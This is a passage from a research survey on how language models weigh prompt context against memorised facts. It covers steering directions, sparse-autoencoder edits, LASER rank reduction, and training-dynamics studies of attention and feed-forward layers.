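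Repetition also made the models favour the prompt's answer. When the prompt stated the falsehood twice, every Pythia model preferred it in 85–97% of cases. When the prompt stated that the capital of Poland is *not* London, the smallest of these models, Pythia-160M, still preferred answers like London in 97% of cases, about as often as without the negation. It seems to copy a city that it has just read, regardless of the sentence's meaning. In Pythia-12B, the negation lowered the preference for such answers from 51% to 9% of cases.

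### Three kinds of conflict

Earlier studies disagree about how readily models accept false documents. In one from 2021, models kept their memorised answer in 47% of cases, while in one from 2024 they followed the document in 96%. Jeripity Venkata argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that such results come from different situations, and proposes a main influence for each:

- **A document alone.** The model sees one document and a question. The coherence of the document should matter most.
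- **A document after the model's own answer.** The model has already answered from memory when the document contradicts it. How well it knows the fact should matter most.
- **An instruction about the source.** The task specifies whether to use the document or stored knowledge. This should outweigh everything else.

The test used 450 questions from PopQA, mostly about films and books, with a single false sentence as the document. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions into three groups by the subject's Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how well models know each fact. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence. Where there are two figures, the first is for the least viewed subjects and the second for the most viewed. The last column comes from a separate set of 100 questions.

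| Model | Document alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 99% | 95% → 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 99% | 95% → 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% → 97% | 96% → 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% → 94% | 64% → 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% → 72% | 85% → 54% | 51% |

The prediction about instructions was the best supported. All five models followed the false sentence in every case when told to use only the document, and much less often when told to use their own knowledge. The second instruction also included a warning that the document might contain errors, which may explain some of the difference.

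The evidence on how well a model knows a fact is harder to interpret, because the main analysis did not control for missing knowledge. Without any document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly. They probably had no correct answer stored for many of the obscure subjects, which may explain part of the trend, as it does in the 31-model comparison. In a variant of the experiment, Llama followed the false sentence for 83% of the questions it had first answered wrongly and 57% of those it had answered correctly, but the other four models showed no clear difference.

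Jeripity Venkata did not test the prediction about coherence, relying instead on the older studies. Fouilhé and colleagues' results with coherent passages support the prediction. But their short prompts also present a single statement with no earlier answer from the model, and the frequency of the country still mattered in 17 models. So how well a model knows a fact seems to matter here too. Claude and GPT-5.5 may show no such effect only because they followed the document almost every time.

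### A direction that sets the choice

If an instruction can switch the source of the answer, the network must represent that instruction somewhere. Minder, Du and colleagues looked for this representation in Llama 3.1 8B in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024). They first trained the model on prompts that contain a false statement, an instruction to follow or ignore it, and a question. For 95% of prompts, the trained model answered correctly under both instructions.

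Activation patching then narrowed the search to layers 12 to 16, where replacing the attention outputs at the final position with those from a run with the opposite instruction switched the answer. The answer given in the prompt had a low probability until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to encode which source to use, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer.

The researchers suspected that a single direction in the residual stream encodes this decision. Let h be the vector at the final position after layer 16, and u a vector of length 1. The dot product u · h measures how far h points along u. To move the decision from one run to another, they exchange only that number:

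h_new = h + (u · h_other − u · h) u

The exchange leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. The direction u was trained, with the model's weights frozen, so that the exchange would make the model give the answer that fits the other run's instruction.

The researchers then used the direction to steer the model. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set u · h to 6 for the prompt answer or −6 for the memorised one. For example, if u · h was 2 and they wanted the memorised answer, they subtracted 8u. The model gave both the right prompt answer and the right memorised answer for 83% of the test items. The same direction worked for 73% of items in the ordinary Instruct model, which had never trained on the task. In the base model, it worked for 0% without examples in the prompt, but for more than 83% with ten. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B have their own directions that work in a similar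 way.

### Editing sparse features

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, split the residual stream into many features with sparse autoencoders and edited only a few of them. Their method, SpARE, needs no training of the model itself:

1. Collect vectors at the final position from prompts with a false passage, and separate the runs that gave the prompt answer from those that gave the memorised one.
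2. Select the features whose strength best predicts which answer the model gave, and assign each to the answer for which it is stronger on average.
3. To promote the memorised answer, weaken the features assigned to the prompt answer and strengthen those assigned to memory.

The averages from step 2 limit the size of each edit. If a prompt feature averages 5 in runs that gave the prompt answer but has a strength of 3 in the current run, SpARE removes only 3, since a feature's strength cannot be negative. If a memory feature averages 4 and has a strength of 1, SpARE adds 3. It then converts these changes back into a vector, scales it and adds it to the residual stream.

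The table shows the effect on NQSwap, a set of questions with passages in which a wrong name replaces the right answer. In each column, SpARE was promoting the kind of answer that the column reports.

| Model | Memorised answers | Prompt answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22% → 44% | 42% → 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27% → 48% | 43% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26% → 44% | 46% → 74% |

In Gemma, this required changing fewer than 0.05% of the features in the edited layers. The edit had to both strengthen the desired features and weaken the others. Strengthening alone did worse than no edit at all, and weakening alone left the model giving neither answer.

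Ordinary prompting came close to SpARE on this test. Given three worked examples showing which source to use, Llama 3 8B gave the memorised answer 44% of the time when the examples relied on memory, and the prompt's answer 73% of the time when they relied on the prompt. On a second set of questions, however, the same model gave the prompt's answer 92% of the time with SpARE and only 52% with worked examples.

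### Comparing the methods

A simpler method does about as well. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, averaged a model's vectors for questions on their own and for the same questions after a false passage. They used the difference between the two averages as a direction, and added or subtracted a multiple of it at one layer. They compared this with the earlier methods on NQSwap, with these shares of memorised answers:

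| Model | Unchanged | Minder and colleagues | SpARE | Lou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 54% | 59% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 51% | 49% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33% | 59% | 77% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 52% | 55% | 59% |

How well steering works depends at least as much on the model as on the method. Every method had a large effect in Gemma and a small one in Qwen3. Bae and colleagues had less success with a similar direction in the Llama 3 models. It switched at most 23% of answers overall on any task, counting only those that did not already come from the desired source.

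A single direction with memory at one end and the prompt at the other is also ambiguous as a measurement, because a value in the middle could mean that both sources support the answer or that neither does. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, therefore use two perpendicular directions, one for each source. They find that explanations containing invented claims point more strongly along the memory direction. But their final score divides the strength of one source by the sum of both, so it shows which source is stronger but still gives the same result when both are strong (6 and 6) as when both are weak (0.1 and 0.1).

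### Steering a choice and relying on a direction

Successful steering shows that a direction can change the answer, but not that the model uses that direction to choose between its prompt and its memory when nobody intervenes.

Minder and colleagues trained their direction specifically to change the answer, so it could work through a route that ordinary runs do not use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) describe this problem with this type of patching as an "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* There is some evidence that Llama does use the direction in ordinary runs. Versions of the model that followed the instructions better also had a larger gap between the values of u · h for the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908. But this is only a correlation, and a direction can separate two cases well without controlling the model's behaviour. In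 *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which concerns conflicting instructions, the direction that best separated the cases scored 0.156 on a measure of steering success, while another direction scored 0.530.

A better test exchanges only values that occur naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) designed one in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* by varying the stated authority of a false claim. For example, a prompt says either "The grass is definitely purple" (high authority) or "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple" (low authority), then asks for the colour of the grass. Qwen2.5-7B gave the prompt's answer in about 90% of high-authority cases and 14% of low-authority cases.

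To find a direction for authority, the researchers used prompts in which the claim was true, so that the direction could not simply encode a conflict between prompt and memory. At each layer, they subtracted the average vector for low-authority prompts from the average for high-authority prompts. At one layer, adding four times this difference to low-authority prompts raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 14% to 76%. But steering this strongly may take the model well outside its normal range.

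### Exchanging natural values

For the main test, Shih and colleagues took pairs of prompts that made the same false claim with high and low authority. They measured each vector's value along the authority direction, z = s · h, where s is the direction scaled to length 1. The low-authority run then received the value from its high-authority partner:

h_new = h_low + (z_high − z_low) s

They made the opposite change in the high-authority run, and repeated the exchange at eight layers. Their measure of success, gap closure, adds the two effects:

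gap closure = (rise in low-authority runs + fall in high-authority runs) / original difference

Suppose the model gives the prompt answer in 90% of high-authority cases and 10% of low-authority ones, a difference of 80 points. If the exchange lowers the first figure to 66% and raises the second to 40%, the gap closure is (24 + 30) / 80, or about 68%. A complete reversal would give 200%, because the formula adds both changes.

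The exchange closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B. Averaged over the two changes, the direction accounted for about a third of the effect of authority in Qwen and less in the others. Random directions had almost no effect. Against stricter comparison directions, which resembled the models' normal variation, the result held clearly in Qwen but only narrowly in Llama and OLMo. This is good evidence that Qwen relies partly on this direction, but much of the effect must depend on other mechanisms.

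Shih and colleagues tried to capture more of the effect of authority in Qwen by adding directions derived from differences between the model's vectors on high- and low-authority conflict prompts. On new facts, a second direction raised the average effect from 33% to 69% of the original difference, and four directions raised it to 84%. To check whether the added directions were specific to authority, they built comparison sets from the same data with the authority labels shuffled. With two directions, all 99 shuffled sets did at least as well as the real one, and with four directions, 66 of 99 did. The added directions affect the answer, but there is no evidence that they represent authority in particular. The first direction had its own controls, so this result does not count against it.

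### Transfer to other questions

In Qwen, the authority direction worked better on the kind of fact it was learned from than on another kind. Shih and colleagues wrote a second set of prompts, about what objects are made of. Exchanging values along a direction learned from these prompts closed 57% of the gap on them, compared with 9% for the direction learned from colours. On colour questions, the colour direction closed 74% of the gap and the materials direction closed 21%.

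The values transferred much better. Keeping the direction for materials but inserting values from colour prompts closed 68% of the gap. The average value for high or low authority worked just as well as the values from individual prompts. Qwen may therefore encode high and low authority as similar values for both kinds of question, but along different directions.

A third comparison used facts about countries and facts about US states. A direction from one set distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly in the other. Exchanging values along this direction changed the share of answers that followed the prompt by less than 4 percentage points at any layer, although the natural difference was 45 to 49 points. The test changed only one layer at a time, so it might have missed an effect spread over several layers.

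These results seem to conflict with those of Lou and colleagues, who report that a direction learned from simple factual conflicts also improves answers based on retrieved documents, long conversations and explicit rules. But Lou and colleagues added their vector at a strength chosen because it worked, while Shih and colleagues exchanged only values that occur naturally. A strong push along a direction that partly overlaps with the relevant one could change the answer in many tasks, even if the model barely uses that direction. The two directions also represent different things, since one comes from comparing questions with and without a passage and the other from comparing two ways of presenting the same claim. One way to test whether models rely on Lou and colleagues' direction would be to exchange natural values along it between runs that follow a passage and runs that do not.

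## Why does training put simple associations in feed-forward layers and copying in attention?

In trained transformers, copying depends mainly on attention, and feed-forward layers supply much of what the model recalls. The design does not reserve feed-forward layers for memory, and attention heads can also store facts. To find out why training produces this division, researchers have studied very small transformers, where they can follow each weight matrix through training.

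### Word pairs first, copying later

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, designed a task that needs both stored associations and copying. The training sequences are strings of characters, and most characters follow one another with the same frequencies as in Shakespeare. The exceptions are a few trigger characters, such as an "a" that is always followed by "b" in one sequence and by "s" in the next. The model can store the ordinary pairs in its weights, but it can predict what comes after a trigger only by copying from earlier in the same sequence.

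A two-layer transformer predicted these characters with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%, as expected if copying requires a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later layer.

To study the order of learning, the researchers simplified the two-layer model. They left the embeddings and several attention matrices at their random starting values and trained four matrices. Two determine where the heads attend, one in each layer. The third turns the output of the second head into a prediction, and the fourth is a linear feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layer can store all the ordinary pairs as a linear associative memory:

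W = sum over i, j of log p(j | i) · u(j) e(i)^T

Here p(j | i) is the probability that character j comes after character i, e(i) is the embedding of i, and u(j) is the output column for j. Given character i, this matrix returns the log-probability of every possible next character.

When all four matrices were trained together, the model learned the ordinary pairs quickly and the copying much later. Bietti and colleagues then froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps to see which had to learn first. The attention patterns did not improve until the second head's output matrix had learned something, but the output matrix could learn while attention was still spread evenly over the text. This is because the character that follows a repeated trigger has always appeared earlier in the sequence, so even an average over all earlier characters contains a weak hint of the answer. Once the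 output matrix turns a "b" in the text into a prediction of "b", attending to the right "b" reduces the error, so the attention patterns can start to improve.

Bietti and colleagues also proved that three gradient steps can produce an induction head in an idealised version of the model. The first step changes the output matrix, the second changes where the second head attends, and the third changes where the first head attends.

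The experiment is weaker evidence about where training stores the ordinary pairs, because the researchers had frozen other matrices that might have stored them and chose the feed-forward layer as the plausible place. The roles also became less distinct late in training, when the feed-forward layer and the second head's output matrix both moved away from their expected contents. The feed-forward layer receives the head's output, so it may have begun using that output to select between a copied character and a common one.

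### Adding the two predictions

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, worked out how the two sources combine in a similar model. The score of a token v after the trigger q is

score(v) = contribution of the induction head + log p(v | q)

The feed-forward layer adds log-probabilities, which are never positive, so it can only lower scores. Suppose the attention head adds 5 to the score of the token it copies, and the most common continuation in the training data has a probability of 0.5, which gives it a score of −0.7. If the copied token has a training probability of 0.1, it scores 5 − 2.3 = 2.7, and the model predicts it. If its training probability is 0.001, it scores 5 − 6.9 = −1.9, and the model predicts the common continuation instead.

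In this model, the attention head's output doesn't match any of the feed-forward keys, so it cannot prevent the layer from retrieving the stored pair. A prompt can therefore override memory only if the head raises the in-context answer's score above the memorised answer's.

### The noisy recall task

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, used a task in which a memorised association and in-context information favour different continuations after the same trigger. It resembles predicting the next word after "John gave a book to". The word "the" is nearly always a possible continuation, but if the text has mentioned Mary, her name may be a better one.

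Each sequence in the task has its own target, drawn at random from N = 65 ordinary characters. After every occurrence of the trigger, the next character is

- the target, with probability 1 − a
- a generic token, with probability a

Each sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next token. The generic token is the same in all sequences, so the model can learn it as a fixed association with the trigger, but it must find the target in the sequence.

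The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with a = 0.5. The full model gave the generic token a probability of about one half, which is correct for this data. When they removed the second feed-forward layer after training, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98. The second attention head attended to places where the target came after the trigger, but not to places where the generic token did. So this model had stored the habit of predicting the generic token in a feed-forward layer and used attention to find the target.

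The model also learned to predict the generic token first, doing so almost every time within about five training steps. The probability of that token then fell towards one half as the induction head formed.

The tendency to predict the generic token was not always in the second feed-forward layer. In the main experiment, both feed-forward layers were non-linear, and removing the first made the model predict the generic token more often. When Chen and colleagues trained a version with a linear second layer, removing either layer improved prediction of the target token, and removing the first improved it more.

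### The first training step

To explain why the feed-forward layer learns simple associations so quickly, Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler model with one attention head and one linear feed-forward layer. All the trained weights start at zero. The vector at each position already includes information about the previous token, so the model does not have to learn a previous-token head.

Their first theorem describes the model after a single gradient step. It concerns the margin, which is the generic token's score minus the highest score of any other token. With η_f and η_v as the learning rates of the feed-forward matrix and of the attention head's value matrix, which transforms what the head reads, the two contributions to the margin are

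feed-forward: about η_f · a

attention: about η_v · a / N

If a is 0.5, N is 65 and both learning rates are 1, the feed-forward layer contributes 0.5 and attention about 0.008.

The difference comes from what each matrix receives as input. A gradient step adds products of inputs and error signals to a matrix. At the last position, the feed-forward layer always receives the trigger. The untrained model gives each of the N + 1 tokens the same small probability, but the generic token is correct in a fraction a of the sequences, so the step links the trigger to the generic token with strength close to a. It creates almost no link to any single target, because each target is correct in only a fraction (1 − a)/N of the sequences.

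The attention head at first receives the average of all the tokens in the text, and any given token makes up only about 1/N of that average. The step links each of these tokens to the generic token with a strength of about a/N. In a new sequence, each token again makes up about 1/N of the average, so the N links add up to

N · (a/N) · (1/N) = a/N

Attention also needs more data. With m training sequences, random variation in the feed-forward margin is about 1/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a modest number of sequences is enough for any vocabulary size. The variation in the attention margin includes a term of about 1/m, which must be well below 1/N for the signal to be reliable, so m must be at least on the order of N. With that much data, attention could learn the habit just as well, but only with a learning rate about N times as high.

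The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, and the experiments on this task used a close variant. Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately. This could reduce the feed-forward layer's advantage, because a weight with a consistently small gradient still gets a normal-sized step.

### Why attention avoids the generic token

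The second theorem covers the next stage, when the feed-forward layer has learned the habit and the attention pattern begins to change. Assuming unlimited data, after one step the head attends more to positions just after a trigger than to all other positions, by a margin of at least order 1/N³. Among the positions after a trigger, it attends more to ordinary characters than to the generic token, by at least order 1/N⁴.

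In the paper's derivation, attention moves away from the generic token because attending to it raises its score less than attending to an ordinary character does, not because the feed-forward layer already predicts it. At this stage the model still predicts the generic token less often than it should, so training moves attention towards positions that raise its score. The first step has linked every ordinary character to the generic token with some strength c. It has linked the generic token to itself only with strength a · c, because that token occurs less often in the text than an ordinary character does. With a = 0.5, attending to the generic token raises its score only half as much as attending to an ordinary character.

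Chen and colleagues point out that the result would reverse if the generic token were more common than the others. This is a serious limitation, because "the" is the most common word in English. The preferences in the theorem are also tiny, since 1/N⁴ is about one in 18 million for N = 65. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the first change but does not explain the trained model's sharp attention pattern.

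When the researchers trained a model on data without generic tokens, its second head attended to every character that came after a trigger. They then continued training on data that included generic tokens, and the head learned to skip the generic tokens.

### Models without feed-forward layers

Without feed-forward layers, a model's attention matrices have to store both the habit and the link from each target in the text to the right prediction. Chen and colleagues studied this case with a single matrix that receives the target and has to predict either the target or the generic token. Their third theorem shows that training stores the two kinds of information in different components of the matrix.

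These components come from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = s(1) · u(1) v(1)^T + s(2) · u(2) v(2)^T + ...

Each part links one input direction, v, to one output direction, u. The singular values, s, measure how strong each part is and are listed from largest to smallest. Keeping only the first k parts gives the best approximation of W with k parts, called its rank-k approximation.

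The table shows invented scores for a matrix with two possible targets, A and B, when the input is A and the generic token should have a probability of about 0.3. The scores for the input B are the same, with A and B swapped.

| Output | Part that distinguishes A from B | Part shared by both inputs | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | −1.1 | 3.0 |
| B | −4.1 | −1.1 | −5.2 |
| Generic token | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

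The total scores give A a probability of 0.69 and the generic token 0.31. The first part has a singular value of 8.2 and the second 3.8. If we keep only the first part, the probability of A rises to 0.98, because this removes the shared part that favoured the generic token and leaves the link from A to A intact.

The theorem proves this for two targets and a between 0.2 and 0.4. As training continues, the full matrix keeps predicting the generic token with probability a, while its rank-1 approximation gets closer to predicting only the target. With more targets, the tendency to predict the generic token still takes up only the weakest component, and the targets take up the rest.

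Simple associations and copying were less cleanly separated in a trained two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. Keeping 5% of the components of one attention matrix in the first layer slightly improved the prediction of the target, but keeping only 1% ruined it. In the models with feed-forward layers, removing a whole one had worked much better. A model can therefore learn simple associations without feed-forward layers, although these layers are a convenient place to store them.

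The same applies to facts. Nichani and colleagues describe how attention alone can store them. The value matrices link each subject to all of its attributes, and each relation to all of its possible answers. Only the right answer receives support from both the subject and the relation, much as in Chughtai and colleagues' account of recall in Pythia.

Simple associations also came first when Nichani and colleagues trained a single attention head, with no feed-forward layer, on such facts. For a time the head used only the relation, so a model at this stage would name a random capital when asked for the capital of France. They proved that this stage occurs in a simplified version of the head when there are many more subjects than relations. The order of learning therefore does not require two kinds of layer. A link that many training examples share gets a strong, consistent signal in either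 kind of layer.

### Learning where to attend

More recent theory suggests that the slow part of training attention is learning to find the right place in the text. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, trained a model with one attention head to decide whether a string of any length contains a particular symbol. The model had to learn from labelled examples which symbol to look for.

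Training only the attention weights or only the output weights provably cannot solve the task for every possible symbol. Taking one step on the attention weights and then fully training the output weights also fails. Training succeeds with one step on the output weights, then one on the attention weights, then further training of the output weights. The order matters because an attention head affects the prediction only through the output weights. Until those weights treat the important symbol differently from the others, the error gives little information about where to attend. The same three-stage order also did better than the alternatives on most of the other tasks tested, including regression and in-context learning.

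The result does not compare attention with feed-forward layers for storing associations. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's model, the output weights combine the head's value matrix with the final layer. The output matrix that learned quickly in Bietti and colleagues' study was also part of an attention head. Both studies fit the view that a model first learns what to predict from a given input, and only then which input to select. A feed-forward layer has an advantage in the first stage because it receives the current token without having to select it.

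Attention can learn quickly when the feed-forward layer already stores the relevant facts. Huang and colleagues proved this for a model that infers a relation from two examples. In their setting, the number of sequences needed to train the attention pattern grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of facts.

### Training with parts of the model frozen

These theories concern the order of learning. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze some of the weights in a small Llama-style transformer at their random starting values and trained the rest, to test which parts need training at all.

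One task was to copy the right value from a list of up to 30 key-value pairs in the prompt. Another was to memorise 262,144 random pairs, with 512 possible values. The last column of the table shows how much information about these memorised pairs the model stored per trainable parameter.

| What was frozen | Copying from the prompt | Memorised pairs | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
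| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 2.98 |
| Feed-forward layers | 100% | 19% | 1.13 |
| Matrices that determine where heads attend | 97% | 69% | 2.25 |
| The attention pattern itself | 11% | 67% | 2.18 |

The model could learn to copy without trained feed-forward layers, but its memorisation was much worse. This was partly because freezing those layers halved the number of trainable parameters. But the model also stored much less per parameter, so the attention matrices and embeddings seem to store random pairs less efficiently than feed-forward layers do.

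Attention contributed to memorisation too. The matrices that determine where heads attend hold only about 8% of the parameters, yet freezing them reduced the share of memorised pairs from 100% to 69%. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and feed-forward layers work together on this task.

The same matrices mattered surprisingly little for copying. The model formed induction heads even when these matrices held random values, presumably because training could adjust the vectors that the matrices compare. Copying failed only when the researchers fixed the attention pattern so that it could not vary with the text. Copying therefore requires attention that depends on the input, which feed-forward layers cannot replace.

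### Removing weak components from trained models

If late feed-forward layers in large models also store generic associations, weakening those layers should bring out other answers. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) had already found this effect in *The Truth is in There*. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), replaces one weight matrix in a trained model with a low-rank approximation, without further training. The researchers try different layers, matrices and ranks, choose the best combination on one part of the data, and measure accuracy on the rest.

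On questions from CounterFact, the best single replacement raised GPT-J's accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. The gains came mostly from late feed-forward layers, particularly the first of their two matrices. Reducing early feed-forward layers made the model worse. Removing many components from attention matrices neither hurt nor helped much.

The benefit varied between models and tasks. Llama 2 7B improved only from 35.6% to 37.6% on CounterFact, and GPT-J did not improve on HotpotQA, a set of questions with longer answers. General prediction also became slightly worse, with GPT-J's perplexity on its training data rising from 4.8 to 5.0 when the researchers reduced the first feed-forward matrix and to 4.9 when they reduced the second.

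GPT-J's training data is public, so Sharma and colleagues could count how often it mentions each subject together with the answer. The facts that the model recovered when they removed the weak components of the matrix were mostly rare in that data. Before the removal, the model had often answered these questions with words such as "the" or "of". When the researchers ran the model with only the weak components, it produced either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as a different language when the question asked for someone's native language.

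Chen and colleagues' theory explains only part of this. In their analysis of the first training step, the link from the trigger to the generic token dominates the feed-forward matrix, so a low-rank approximation would tend to keep it. Their third theorem places this link in the weakest component, but for a matrix that also stores the targets. The wrong answers of the right type are also not generic words. They resemble the random capitals in the intermediate stage that Nichani and colleagues found, although no experiment has connected the two. Sharma and colleagues do not explain why the weak components contain such answers, or why this happens mainly in late layers.

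### "Madrid is located in"

Chen and colleagues applied LASER to Pythia-1B, keeping only 1.25% of the components of one matrix in the last feed-forward layer. The table gives the probabilities of the next word after "Madrid is located in".

| Next word | Full model | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

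The full model had already stored the country, since it continued the prompt with "the north of Spain". After LASER, it answered "Spain" directly. The unmodified model also predicts "Spain" when the prompt is clearer, as in "Madrid is located in the country of". LASER therefore changed how the model continued the sentence more than which facts it stored. On 20 prompts of this kind, LASER also lowered the probability of "the" relative to the right answer in Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

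Pythia's developers published copies of the models from many points in training, so researchers can check what the models learned first. Pythia models of three sizes learned to predict "the" after prepositions within about ten steps. Chen and colleagues also tested Pythia-1B on sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the model should copy the name "Mary". It began to favour the right name over both "the" and the other name only after about 2,000 steps. At step 14,000, the right name was 2.3 times as likely as "the" in the full model and 12.3 times as likely after LASER. Pythia learned to predict "the" before it learned to copy, as the small models did, though this does not show that the cause is the same.

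Chen and colleagues also tried LASER on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using prompts with one to eight worked examples. The table shows accuracy before and after LASER.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 72.2% → 74.4% | 78.2% → 77.0% | 82.7% → 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% → 46.1% | 50.0% → 50.7% | 57.6% → 55.9% | 56.0% → 53.8% |
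| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6% → 73.6% | 74.7% → 75.6% | 78.5% → 77.7% | 79.7% → 77.0% |

All three models improved with one or two examples and got worse with four or with eight, the usual number for this test. The gains were small, except for Phi-3 with one example. Chen and colleagues suggest that LASER removes misleading associations and so helps the models reason from the prompt. But a general improvement in reasoning should also help with eight examples. LASER may instead make up for missing guidance about the form of the answer, which longer prompts already provide. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

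### Why "Spain" counts as reasoning

Chen and colleagues contrast "distributional associations" with "in-context reasoning" in the title of their paper. A distributional association depends only on the last token, such as "the" after "in", and anything that combines several tokens of the prompt counts as reasoning. This differs from the usual distinction between memorised information and information in the prompt. Answering "Spain" counts as reasoning because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in", though the researchers acknowledge that one could also regard it as retrieving an association.

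The prompt never mentions Spain, however, so the link from Madrid to Spain must come from the weights, as does the tendency to predict "the". In the Madrid experiment, LASER weakened one stored association and made another more visible. The theorems do not cover associations like the one between Madrid and Spain, because in the noisy recall task the target always appears in the text and the model only has to store the trigger's association with the generic token.

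The paper therefore gives a reason for simple associations to end up in feed-forward layers, at least in a simplified model near the start of training. It does not show that facts are stored there. The Madrid result shows only that "Spain" did not depend on the components that LASER removed from the last layer. The fact could still come from earlier feed-forward layers at the word "Madrid", as the enrichment experiments suggest for other models, or from attention heads. Sharma and colleagues found that reducing early feed-forward layers harms GPT-J's recall, which is consistent with the first possibility, but damage to those layers could also disrupt recall without removing any facts.

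## What in the training data decides whether a model memorises or learns from context?

During training, a model can often predict the next word in two ways. If an article names the capital of Poland twice, the model can copy the second "Warsaw" from the first, or it can store the association between Poland and Warsaw, which many other articles repeat. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) designed a task in which both methods work, and varied the training data to see which one a transformer learned.

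### Labelling handwritten characters

The task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets with 20 handwritten drawings of each. A training sequence contains eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image whose label the model has to predict. A character keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can memorise the label. In "bursty" sequences, the character in the last image also appears three times among the first eight, so the model can instead copy the label from the sequence. Another character also appears three times, so choosing the most common label does not work. In the remaining sequences, the images are random, so there is rarely a label to copy.

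Both strategies succeed on bursty sequences, so Chan and colleagues tested the trained models on sequences that only one strategy can solve:

- To test in-context learning, they showed four images each of two characters that the model had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Stored labels are useless here, and guessing between the two gives 50%.
- To test in-weights learning, they ended the sequence with a familiar character that did not appear earlier in it. The model has nothing to copy, and guessing is right about once in 1,600 cases.

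As the number of bursty sequences in the training data rose, the models got better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and many characters. It also became stronger when a character had several possible labels, or when its drawings varied more. Variation made both strategies harder, but it hampered memorising more.

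Natural text has similar properties. A surname can appear many times in one news article and be absent from thousands of others, and the same name can refer to different people. But the data alone is not enough. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, never did better than chance on the in-context test, even at the same size.

### Common and rare characters

When all characters were equally common, no model was good at both tests. Chan and colleagues then made the frequencies unequal, so that the x-th most common character appeared in proportion to

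1 / x^α

With α = 0 all characters are equally common, and with α = 1 the distribution resembles that of words in English. For 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up about 29% of the total when α = 1, compared with 0.08% when α = 0.

At α = 1, the same model memorised the labels of the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from context. With a stronger skew, it lost the ability to learn new ones from context. It did not memorise the rarer characters at any value of α. Yu and colleagues found a similar difference between common and rare countries in Pythia-1.4b.

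### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports training for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. Accuracy on the in-context test rose and then fell, while the training error kept falling. The fall in accuracy was unexpected, because copying the label from the context solves every bursty sequence.

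Deeper models did not keep the ability to learn in context for longer. With more characters, in-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly. When the researchers replaced the images with token embeddings from Llama models, sorted into 3,200 groups of five, it faded even sooner. The embeddings came from a language model, but the task was still to label items, not to continue text. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, seemed to prevent the fading.

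### Competition and cooperation

Two years later, largely the same group examined the cause in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) shortened the sequences to two labelled images and a query, and added a test that swaps the images' training labels. Suppose character X had the label 24 in training and Y had 25, but the test sequence labels X as 25 and Y as 24. When the query is X, a model that relies on context outputs 25 and one that relies on memory outputs 24. The model output 25 early in training and 24 later.

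The later strategy still depended on context, because the model had learned to use its stored associations to pick one of the labels in the sequence and then copy it. When the right label appeared in the sequence next to the wrong image, the model preferred it to the other label 98.7% of the time. When the right label was absent, the model almost never produced it (0.08% of cases, where chance is 0.008%).

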